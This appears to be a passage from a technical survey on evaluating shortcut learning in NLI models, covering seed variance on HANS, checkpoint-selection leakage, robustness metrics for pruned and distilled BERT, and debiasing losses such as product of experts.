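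The small error is enough for a claim about these 30 templates alone, but a claim about overlap or syntax in general needs the larger template error. Even that is a rough guide, because the HANS templates were chosen by hand, not at random.

The pairs in FEVER-Symmetric also form groups, because they share claims and evidence, but here the simple formula can overstate or understate the sampling error. A claim-only model gets exactly two pairs right in every complete group of four, so its score would not vary between samples of these groups. If a model got each group entirely right or entirely wrong, the true sampling error would be twice what the formula gives.

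### One hundred BERT models

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a fine-tuning run. In the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues, the seed set the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. Everything else, including BERT's pre-trained weights, was the same in every run. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
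|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
| HANS non-entailment, overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| HANS non-entailment, subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| HANS non-entailment, constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |
| Subject-object swaps only | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrases only | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Passives only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who trained only one model could have concluded either that BERT ignores who did what to whom or that it usually gets this right, depending on the run. Every run failed on passives, but results on the other overlap templates varied. Most of this variation is not visible in the overall HANS score because the non-entailment overlap pairs make up only a sixth of the dataset. The 50-point gap between the best and worst runs on these pairs changes the overall score by only about 8 points.

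On MNLI, the models had similar average scores and also agreed on most individual pairs. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the development pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526. Some of the 526 have doubtful labels, but others are non-entailment pairs with high word overlap, such as one in which the hypothesis swaps the names of two horses.

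### Splitting the variance

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained eight models ten times each on MNLI and SNLI together and looked for the source of the instability. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of accuracy over runs, on N examples, is then

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) · Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

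The first term comes from individual answers that change between runs, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from answers that change together, and adding more examples of the same kind does not remove it. The table gives the square roots of these terms for BERT, in points, so the squares of the entries add up, not the entries themselves.

| Test set | Total | Individual answers | Answers changing together |
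|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI, hard pairs only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress test on numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

If BERT's answers to different HANS examples had varied independently across training runs, its score would have had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Almost all of the actual variance comes from examples whose answers change together, and a plot of the correlations has clear blocks that match the HANS templates. The hard SNLI pairs also test for shortcuts, but people wrote them, and scores on them are far more stable. Zhou and colleagues recommend that papers report both the independent variance and the covariance between examples, and that new test sets use more varied sentences.

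A model can score consistently across runs without being robust. ESIM, the older network that labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailment, had a mean accuracy of 49.9% on HANS, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points across runs.

### Why equal models behave differently elsewhere

MNLI has so few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic that a model that uses the heuristic can have nearly the same training error as one that parses the sentence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions are about equally good on MNLI, and that the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one a fine-tuning run reaches.

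Some direct evidence comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, who used the same 100 models. They mixed the weights θ of two models in varying proportions,

θ_α = α · θ_A + (1 − α) · θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

and measured the loss (the error that training tries to minimise) of each mixture on MNLI. Between two models that did well on the HANS overlap pairs, the loss stayed low. It also stayed low between two that did badly. Between a good model and a bad one it rose, as if the two lay in separate valleys with a ridge between them.

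Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by the height of these ridges, using only MNLI data, and the groups predicted accuracy on the HANS overlap pairs. Models in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. BERT models trained on QQP also fell into groups, which predicted their accuracy on PAWS-QQP. Later in training, some QQP models near the boundary moved to the better group, but those well inside the worse group became more firmly settled there. The two MNLI groups differed somewhat in their MNLI scores, so they were only approximately equal on ID data.

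### Three ways to choose a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Zhou and colleagues saved one every 500 steps, or 117 per run. A paper normally reports the score of only one checkpoint. Researchers can choose the one with the best ID score, the last one, with the length of training fixed in advance, or the one with the best OOD score.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, compared the checkpoint with the best ID score, the one with the best OOD score and the last one. They fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, using ten different samples for each model size. The OOD test was the overlap part of HANS. With the best ID checkpoint, only the largest models did well on HANS, but with the best OOD checkpoint,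 smaller ones did too, so the same training runs could support opposite conclusions about small models. When the 2.7-billion-parameter model was trained on RTE, seven of the ten runs scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE at the best OOD checkpoint. The last checkpoint did well on HANS in some of the RTE runs but usually did poorly after training on MNLI.

Choosing a checkpoint by its OOD score leaks information in two ways. First, the highest of many fluctuating scores is partly luck, so it overstates how well the chosen checkpoint would do on new pairs. Using a separate set of OOD pairs for the final test removes this problem. Second, the OOD scores show which checkpoint relies less on the shortcut, which a user who didn't know about the shortcut could not find out. Separate test pairs don't fix this because they come from the same challenge set.

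Zhou and colleagues chose BERT checkpoints on 80% of HANS and tested them on the other 20%, so that no pair was used for both. The mean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose checkpoints on MNLI. The standard deviation hardly changed (1.51 and 1.57 points). A new method could therefore appear to gain 2.7 points over a baseline just because its checkpoints were chosen on HANS and the baseline's on MNLI.

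Getting this advantage takes very little data. For OPT with 13 billion parameters, Mosbach and colleagues found that accuracy on 50 random OOD examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set over the course of training, so 50 examples were enough to pick the best checkpoint. A score obtained this way shows what a training run can produce when the researcher knows the shortcut in advance. To measure what the training method achieves without that knowledge, the researcher has to choose the checkpoint by ID score or fix the training length beforehand.

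When Liu and colleagues searched a fine-tuned BERT for weights to remove, using a loss meant to reduce bias, they ignored the first 70% of training and chose the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy from the rest. OOD accuracy rose steadily during training, but ID accuracy peaked early, dipped and later recovered, so the best ID score often came from an early checkpoint with poor OOD accuracy.

This rule does not use OOD scores to choose individual checkpoints. But Liu and colleagues adopted it because they had seen the OOD curves, so some information leaked. The leak is much smaller than if they had chosen each checkpoint by its HANS score, since they used one cutoff for every run of this kind. A more serious problem is that they applied the rule only to this search method and chose from the whole of training for their other methods, which makes the comparisons slightly unequal. Using the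 same cutoff for every method, or setting it on a different task, would have avoided this.

### How OOD accuracy moves during a run

The choice of checkpoint matters most when OOD accuracy varies a lot during training while ID accuracy does not. Zhou and colleagues found that, as BERT trained, its accuracy changed smoothly on MNLI and SNLI but fluctuated strongly on HANS and the stress test on numbers, where two neighbouring checkpoints could have very different accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in some OPT runs, including sudden changes in OOD accuracy after about 75 steps.

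OOD accuracy fluctuates less during fine-tuning in some models than in others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi et al., 2025) fine-tuned OPT and a newer model family, OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI and tracked their accuracy on seven OOD test sets, including HANS and PAWS. OPT's OOD accuracy oscillated widely, while OLMo2's was relatively stable. This may be partly because the smaller OLMo2 models learned little. The one with 13 billion parameters reached only 61.2% on MNLI with neutral pairs removed, where chance is 50%, and 51.3% on HANS. But the largest OLMo2 model learned much more, and its OOD accuracy was also steady.

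Separate training runs can give different results even when the curve within each run is steady. With 128 MNLI examples and the best ID checkpoint, the largest OLMo2 model scored 61.5% on HANS, with a spread of 7.4 points over three runs. The largest OPT model scored 59.3%, with a spread of 6.2 points. A stable training curve makes the choice of checkpoint less of a concern, but more than one run is still needed.

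### How many seeds a 3-point gain needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method improves BERT's HANS accuracy by 3 points. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ the gain, each method needs about

k = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. With the 1.51 points that Zhou and colleagues found for BERT on HANS,

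k = 2 × 7.84 × 2.28 / 9 = 3.97

or four seeds per method. The formula treats σ as known, however. A t-test, which estimates it from the runs themselves, needs six.

The variation between training runs depends heavily on which score is being compared. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports a standard deviation of 6.15 points over six runs for BERT on the non-entailment half of HANS.

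| Score in which the gain is 3 points | Standard deviation | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 1.51 | 4 |
| HANS, non-entailment | 6.15 | 66 |
| HANS, non-entailment overlap | 12 | 251 |
| HANS, subject-object swaps | 17 | 504 |

Even the first row's figure of four seeds is optimistic. The standard deviation of 1.51 comes from only ten runs, and its 95% interval is about 1.0 to 2.8, which corresponds to anything from 2 to 14 seeds. In the runs of Sanh and colleagues, accuracy on the entailment half hardly varied, so the standard deviation for HANS as a whole must have been about 3 points, for which the formula gives 16 seeds. Planning for 15 to 20 seeds is therefore safer.

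Large gains take far fewer runs to detect. One of the debiasing methods that Sanh and colleagues tested raised non-entailment accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4%, a gain more than eight times the standard error of the difference with six runs of each model. But more runs can't make up for having only 30 templates. If a 3-point average gain comes almost entirely from two or three templates, resampling by template will give a wide interval however many models the researcher trains.

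## Comparing models by how far their accuracy falls

Two models with different ID accuracies are hard to compare, even with enough test pairs and seeds. Suppose one model scores 80% on an ID set and 75% on an OOD set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to argue that OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, since a more accurate model usually scores higher on both sets.

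### Four measures

The absolute drop is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in points. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide which OOD tests are still worth running. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and set aside a test if some model scored over 90% on the ID data and lost at most 3 points on the OOD data. Fourteen pairs of training and test sets met this condition, but most of the paraphrase and fact verification pairs did not. The best PAWS-QQP score was 50.9%, 42.2 points below the same model's ID accuracy. On HANS, the best scores were 98.9% for the overlap part, 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents. The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, because the three parts are equal in size and their best scores average only 80.1%.

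The proportional drop divides the absolute drop by the ID accuracy:

Δ = (ID − OOD) / ID

A fall from 90% to 80% is then a drop of 11%, and a fall from 60% to 50% a drop of 17%.

Relative bias compares two proportional drops. Du and colleagues introduced it for compressed versions of BERT, with the full BERT-base model as the reference:

relative bias = Δ of the compressed model / Δ of BERT-base

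A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT does.

The fourth measure is the distance from a trend. A researcher fits a curve β that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy for a group of ordinary models, and calculates

effective robustness = OOD − β(ID)

Taori and colleagues also compare OOD accuracy before and after a change to the model, because a change can lower both in-distribution and OOD accuracy and still leave the model above the trend. On one video test, networks trained to resist small image perturbations were on average 6.7 points above the trend. But among those with the ResNet50 architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by 8.5 points on average.

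All four measures start from ID accuracy, so any extra difficulty of the OOD set also appears as a lack of robustness. For example, BERT loses 57 points between QQP and PAWS-QQP, and about 5 of those remain even after training on PAWS pairs, so they may reflect harder pairs. This problem is small on HANS, because BERT scored 100% after training on the same templates.

### Pruned BERT models

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. Du and colleagues removed the weights with the smallest absolute values in stages while they fine-tuned BERT. For 60% sparsity, the relative bias on MNLI and HANS is

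[(83.4 − 52.8) / 83.4] / [(84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2] = 0.367 / 0.290 = 1.266

The table gives their results, averaged over three runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies by methods explained below.

| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | Absolute drop | Relative bias | Distance from trend | Share of BERT's HANS margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (BERT-base) | 84.2% | 59.8% | 24.4 | 1 | −0.4 | 100% |
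| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 28.9 | 1.182 | −5.3 | 56% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 29.3 | 1.204 | −4.9 | 48% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 30.6 | 1.266 | −5.1 | 29% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 29.6 | 1.249 | −1.2 | 22% |

The models in the 20% row can be compared without a special measure, because the pruned model's MNLI accuracy is as good as before while its HANS accuracy is 4.3 points lower. Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads in three different ways. MNLI accuracy stayed between 84.0% and 84.2%, while HANS accuracy fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%. Earlier work had found that light pruning of this kind can even improve ID accuracy, and here too the drop on HANS could not be detected from MNLI accuracy.

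At higher sparsity, the measures start to disagree.

### When relative bias improves as the model gets worse

Between 60% and 70% sparsity, relative bias improves from 1.266 to 1.249 because the model gets worse at MNLI. MNLI accuracy falls by 1.6 points, while HANS accuracy falls by only 0.6 because it is already close to the 50% that a model gets by always answering "entailment", so the gap between them narrows.

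A model that scores exactly 50% on HANS has a relative bias below 1 if its MNLI accuracy is below 70.4%. *A Win-win Deal*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that BERT with 90% of its weights pruned scored 72.1% on MNLI and 52.6% on HANS. Measured against Du and colleagues' BERT-base, the pruned model has a relative bias of 0.93, which would make it more robust than BERT.

The distillation results have the same problem. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and DistilBERT and MiniLM were both distilled from BERT. Du and colleagues compared them with two models of the same size, 66 million parameters, made without distillation. One consists of BERT's first six layers, and the other has six layers pre-trained from scratch.

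| Model | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias, published | Relative bias, from the accuracies shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.289 | 1.304 |
| MiniLM | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.309 | 1.316 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.247 | 1.247 |
| Six layers, pre-trained | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.229 | 1.243 |

MiniLM is more accurate than DistilBERT on both test sets, yet its relative bias is worse. Du and colleagues conclude that distillation harms robustness, since the two distilled models have the highest relative bias. But the four models' HANS scores lie within one point of each other. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, as Zhou and colleagues found for BERT, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is larger than any of these gaps. All four models lost about 8 points compared with BERT, so their smaller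 size is more likely than distillation to have caused most of the loss on HANS. FEVER-Symmetric supports the conclusion about distillation somewhat better, because the pre-trained six-layer model beat both distilled models on it by 1 to 3 points.

Relative bias also depends heavily on the reference model. If BERT-base had scored 56.8% on HANS instead of 59.8%, a difference that could easily arise between seeds, the relative bias at 60% sparsity would be 1.13 instead of 1.27. Switching to a reference model with a different architecture has an even larger effect. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) reports 89.6% on MNLI and 76.6% on HANS for RoBERTa-large, and 83.8% and 59.9% for the smaller DistilRoBERTa. DistilRoBERTa's relative bias is 1.97 with RoBERTa-large as the reference and 0.98 with BERT-base.

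### Subtracting chance

One remedy is to count only the accuracy above a baseline. For each test set, the share of the reference model's margin that a compressed model keeps is

(compressed model − baseline) / (reference model − baseline)

On HANS the baseline is 50%, so BERT's margin over it is 9.8 points. The model with 60% sparsity keeps 2.8 of those points, or 29%, and the one with 70% sparsity keeps 2.2, or 22%. On MNLI, where always answering "entailment" scores 35.4%, the two models keep 98% and 95% of BERT's margin. Both shares now fall as accuracy falls. The difference between the losses is also much clearer, since a model can keep nearly all of BERT's margin on MNLI and lose about three quarters of it on HANS.

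The correction doesn't remove noise. The difference between 29% and 22% is still only 0.6 points of HANS accuracy, or half a standard error. The shares also become unstable when the margin in the denominator is small, and they would be useless for a reference model at 51%.

Subtracting a baseline works on HANS because always giving the same answer scores 50%, whichever answer it is. On PAWS-QQP, doing so scores 28.2% or 71.8%, depending on the answer. BERT's 34.7% lies between the two, so there is no obvious baseline to subtract. Balanced accuracy would solve this, but it requires separate results for duplicates and non-duplicates.

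### What gets lost in the average

For QQP, Du and colleagues pooled the pairs from PAWS-Wiki and PAWS-QQP before calculating relative bias. PAWS-Wiki gets 92% of the weight because it is much larger. On PAWS-QQP, MiniLM scored 31.0% and BERT scored 34.7%, so MiniLM's relative bias on that set alone would be 1.060. Its pooled value is 1.039, almost the same as for PAWS-Wiki alone (1.038), so the reported robustness for QQP mostly reflects results on encyclopaedia sentences.

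They then averaged relative bias over the three tasks, which weights the tasks unequally for another reason. If ID accuracy stays the same, each lost point of OOD accuracy adds 1 / (ID − OOD) to relative bias, where ID and OOD are BERT's own scores. That is 1 / 24.4 = 0.041 on HANS but only 1 / 43.1 = 0.023 on the pooled PAWS pairs, so a lost point counts less where BERT's own accuracy drops more. This is partly why pruned models have relative biases of only 1.04 to 1.07 on QQP.

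### Fitting a trend

To measure distance from a trend, a researcher first needs ID and OOD accuracies for a number of ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 image classifiers. Accuracies have limits at 0 and 100%, so they first stretched the scale with the transformation that *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also gives:

logit(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x)

On one of their tests, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy almost perfectly.

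Four uncompressed models provide a rough line for MNLI and HANS. Besides BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, they are BERT-large (86.8% and 69.4%) and RoBERTa-base (87.1% and 68.3%), both from Liu and colleagues. The best-fitting line is

logit(HANS) = 1.628 · logit(MNLI) − 2.311

The trend predicts that the model with 60% sparsity, which scored 83.4% on MNLI, will score 57.9% on HANS. It scored 52.8%, 5.1 points below the trend. At 70% sparsity, the prediction is 53.4%, only 1.2 points above the actual score, so the model once again seems to have become more robust. Four models from three studies with different training settings are far too few for a serious estimate, but they are enough to show a problem with the method.

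Below 80.5% on MNLI, the line predicts HANS scores under 50%, but models that follow the heuristics stay at 50%. ESIM scores 77% on MNLI, so the line predicts 41.5% on HANS. Its actual score of 50.2% would put it 8.7 points above the trend, even though it labels nearly every pair as entailment. Taori and colleagues had a similar problem with ImageNet-A, a set of images that a particular network had misclassified. Because models weaker than that network scored near chance and stronger ones improved quickly, Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group. A trend for HANS would similarly need a flat section at 50%.

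There may also be no trend between ID and OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites studies where higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and the BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, whose HANS scores varied widely at nearly the same MNLI accuracy. A line fitted to single runs like these would predict OOD accuracy poorly.

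Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, avoid extrapolation by training each model on samples of different sizes from the ID data. They plot each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and compare the curves at the same ID accuracy. In natural language inference, BERT models with 2 to 24 layers had nearly the same average OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy, while pre-training on more text raised it. They warn that individual test sets can differ from the average, so the result doesn't establish how model size affects HANS scores.

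The same method would suit pruning. A researcher could fine-tune the full BERT on smaller and smaller parts of MNLI until its accuracy fell to 81.8%, then compare its HANS score with the pruned model's 52.2%. If the full model also scored about 52%, pruning would have done no more harm to HANS accuracy than expected from the lower MNLI accuracy. However, Du and colleagues found that the gap between the easy and hard parts of MNLI grew from 16.1 points at 40% sparsity to 22.7 points at 85%, which suggests extra harm and doesn't depend on HANS.

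### A study with the opposite result

Liu and colleagues pruned BERT on the same three tasks and found that standard pruning slightly improved its scores on HANS and PAWS. They suggest that pruning may remove weights connected with the shortcut. One of their two methods removes the smallest weights, as Du and colleagues did. The other, mask training, leaves every weight at its fine-tuned value and learns which ones to keep.

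| | Du and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When pruning happens | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| Training of the full BERT | 5 epochs (passes through the data) | 3 epochs |
| Training of the pruned model | 5 epochs in total | The same 3 epochs, then up to 5 more on MNLI and up to 7 more on QQP and FEVER |
| Learning rate on MNLI | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Score on QQP and PAWS | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
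| Choice of checkpoint | Fixed training length | Best ID score |
| Runs | 3 | 4 |

Differences in the metric and in the definition of sparsity can't explain the conflict. Both studies use accuracy on HANS, although weighted F1 inflates the PAWS scores of badly damaged models. Liu and colleagues define sparsity as a share of the 84 million weights in BERT's transformer layers. Du and colleagues give parameter counts as shares of all 109 million, even though they left the word embeddings unpruned. Taken literally, their 20% sparsity would be 26% by Liu and colleagues' definition. But Liu and colleagues report robust versions of BERT at sparsities from 20% to 70%, while Du and colleagues found that HANS accuracy had already fallen at the lowest sparsity they tested.

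Training length is the most plausible explanation. OOD accuracy often keeps rising after ID accuracy has levelled off, which is why Du and colleagues trained every model for five epochs. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a pruned model could have had up to eight epochs of training on MNLI and the full BERT only three. The small gain on HANS might therefore come from the extra training rather than from removing weights. This explanation is less direct for mask training, which doesn't change the weights themselves, but choosing which weights to keep is also a powerful form of learning. When Liu and colleagues added HANS training pairs to the data used to train the mask, the resulting models scored nearly 100% on HANS, even though their remaining weights were unchanged.

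The choice of checkpoint could have had a similar effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded early checkpoints when training masks on the fine-tuned BERT, but not for the full BERT.

Neither study tested these explanations. The obvious test is to fine-tune the full BERT for as long as the pruned one, with the same learning rate and checkpoint rule, and see whether the gain remains. Until then, Du and colleagues provide the better evidence about removing small weights, because they held training length constant. Their results don't show that every kind of pruning reduces robustness.

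The details of the pruning method matter. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, pruned BERT in eight ways and trained 30 copies of each version. For every test example, they compared the most frequent answer of the pruned copies with that of the unpruned ones. At 50% sparsity on SNLI, the two answers differed on 5% to 26% of the examples, depending on the method. Accuracy fell much further on these examples than on the test set as a whole. *What Happens When Small Is Made Smaller?* (2024) found that pruning improved OOD results for some languages and did little for others.

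Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, studied another kind of robustness. They tested BERT on film reviews against a program that replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes. BERT was right on 94.1% of the original reviews and 12.2% of the attacked ones. A version with 20% of its weights removed by size scored 94.0% and 7.2%. When they trained the mask to resist such attacks, the scores were 93.8% and 55.6%. This fits the view that ordinary pruning does some harm and that a mask trained for a purpose can help a lot, but resistance to synonyms is different from sensitivity to word order.

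Newer work compresses far larger models. *UniComp* (2026), for example, evaluates compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and gives an interval with each score, which makes differences as small as 0.6 points easier to judge.

### Equal on MNLI, different on HANS

Bhaskar and colleagues removed whole attention heads from one fine-tuned BERT model. They kept its weights fixed and chose which heads to remove by training a mask to reproduce the full model's predictions, so extra training on the correct labels could not improve the result. With 50% of the components removed, the pruned models from 12 seeds all scored within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. On HANS pairs with a clause after "if", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, while the full model scored 33.0%.

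None of these reduced networks was the best on every type of HANS pair. One got 50.2% of the "if" pairs and 19.5% of the subject-object swaps right, while another got 18.0% of the "if" pairs and 41.4% of the swaps right. An average over HANS would hide this difference, and every measure in this section starts from such an average.

RoBERTa gave similar results at 50% sparsity:

| Test pairs | Full RoBERTa | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 | Mean |
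|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 87.5% | 84.1% | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Subject-object swaps | 99.4% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 67.4% |
| Prepositional phrases | 93.2% | 52.2% | 86.4% | 69.1% |
| Clause after "if" | 83.1% | 45.6% | 79.8% | 62.2% |
| Clause after a verb | 72.6% | 42.3% | 75.6% | 60.4% |

Sparser networks did worse. With 70% of the components removed, the BERT versions still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the non-entailment pairs in HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured how small a network could be while staying within 3 points of the full model. During fine-tuning, the size needed to stay that close on MNLI remained roughly constant, but the size needed on HANS grew sharply as the model began to get the non-entailment pairs right. BERT evidently needs some parts for HANS that it can do without on MNLI, which would explain why the MNLI score is such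 a poor indicator of failure on HANS.

GPT-2, an older text generator, appears to be an exception, probably because its sparser versions were more likely to label any pair non-entailment. On the "if" pairs, where non-entailment is the right answer, its reduced versions averaged 26.9% accuracy at 40% sparsity and 33.9% at 60%. Over the same range, accuracy on a group of entailment pairs with relative clauses fell from 98.1% to 85.3%. A drop calculated from the non-entailment pairs alone would have counted the change as a gain in robustness.

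## Judging a training method that claims to remove shortcuts

Many published scores on HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric come from papers that propose a debiasing method. Most of these methods keep the same model and training data and change only the loss. They use a second, deliberately crude model to identify which training examples should count less.

### The bias model and three losses

This second model, called a bias model, should do well on the training data and badly on the challenge set, because it can use little besides the shortcut. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) built one from five features of a sentence pair, including whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise and whether they form an unbroken run there. For FEVER, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019)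 used a classifier whose only input is the claim. The bias model is used only during training, and the main model is tested without it.

Let p_k be the main model's probability for label k, b_k the bias model's, and y the correct label. Ordinary training minimises −log p_y. Example reweighting multiplies this loss by a weight that shrinks as the bias model gets better at the example:

L = −(1 − b_y) · log p_y

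Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and trains the main model to make the product right:

L = −log( p_y · b_y / Σ_k p_k · b_k )

Confidence regularisation, which Utama and colleagues introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, first trains a teacher, an ordinary copy of the same model with probabilities t_k. It then flattens the teacher's answer where the bias model does well, and the main model learns to match the result:

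L = −Σ_k s_k · log p_k, with s_k = t_k^(1 − b_y) / Σ_j t_j^(1 − b_y)

The results below also include two variants. Debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi et al.) raises the weight (1 − b_y) to a power γ, usually 2. Learned-mixin (Clark et al.) replaces b_k in the product with b_k^g, where the main model computes g for each example. It can set g near zero, so that the bias model has almost no effect on the product.

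### One training example in numbers

For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" might be paired with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and labeled entailment. The main model might still be unsure, while the bias model is confident because the words match. The gradient for a label, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the main model's raw score for that label, equals the label's predicted probability, minus 1 if that label is correct. Product of experts uses the two models' combined probability here instead of the main model's own probability.

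| Label | Main model | Bias model | Combined | Ordinary gradient | Product-of-experts gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (correct) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.947 | −0.500 | −0.053 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.300 | 0.032 |
| Contradiction | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.021 |

Multiplying the two columns gives 0.450, 0.015 and 0.010, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.475, gives the combined probabilities. The combined prediction is already nearly right, so the gradient shrinks to about a tenth and the main model learns little from this pair.

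If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge" and the label is neutral, with both models' probabilities unchanged, the gradient for neutral is −0.968 with product of experts and −0.700 without. The gradient also stays large for longer with product of experts. Once the main model gives neutral 0.80 and the other labels 0.10 each, the gradient is only −0.20 in ordinary training but still −0.70 with product of experts, because the main model has to outweigh the high probability that the bias model gives to a wrong label. If the bias model gives each label one third, the two gradients are identical.

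Reweighting would multiply the ordinary gradient by 0.10 for the first pair and by 0.95 for the second, so it shrinks the gradient on easy examples without ever enlarging it on hard ones. Confidence regularisation softens the teacher's probabilities for the first pair from 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to a target of 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. The main model gives entailment 0.50, so training lowers its confidence towards 0.42. Entailment remains the most likely label, so the model still learns something from easy examples.

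Product of experts assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut carries no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding two things to MNLI hypotheses: a number at the start that usually gave away the label, and a marker at the end that showed when the number was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias model's expected errors, which hurt its predictions when it was used without the bias model. On test data with random numbers, product of experts scored 71.9%, compared with 75.8% for learned-mixin and 63.2% for ordinary training. Reweighting did worse than product of experts when the number only ruled out one of the three labels, scoring 70.4% against 77.3%. In that case the bias model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% almost every time, so reweighting treated all examples nearly equally.

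### Results on HANS and their cost on MNLI

The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT-base before and after debiasing. It includes results from *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) and from Sanh and colleagues, both of whom build their bias models without specifying a shortcut in advance.

| Study | Method | MNLI | HANS | Standard deviation on HANS | Runs |
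|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 | Not given | Not given |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 | Not given | Not given |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 84.2 | 61.9 → 66.3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Debiased focal loss | 84.5 → 84.0 | 61.9 → 69.3 | 0.2 | 4 |
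| Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | Product of experts | 1.6 points lower (test set) | 61.1 → 69.2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Utama and colleagues, *Mind the Trade-off* | Confidence regularisation | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Utama and colleagues, unknown biases | Product of experts | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 | Not given | 5 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 | 8.1 (entailment), 5.9 (non-entailment) | 6 |

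Every method improves accuracy on HANS, but the gain from product of experts ranges from 4.4 to 8.1 points between studies. That range is wider than most gaps between methods within one study, so beating a score copied from another paper by a point or two is very weak evidence that a new method is better. The methods differ more clearly in how much accuracy they lose on MNLI. Confidence regularisation loses none, while product of experts loses between 0.3 and 3.8 points.

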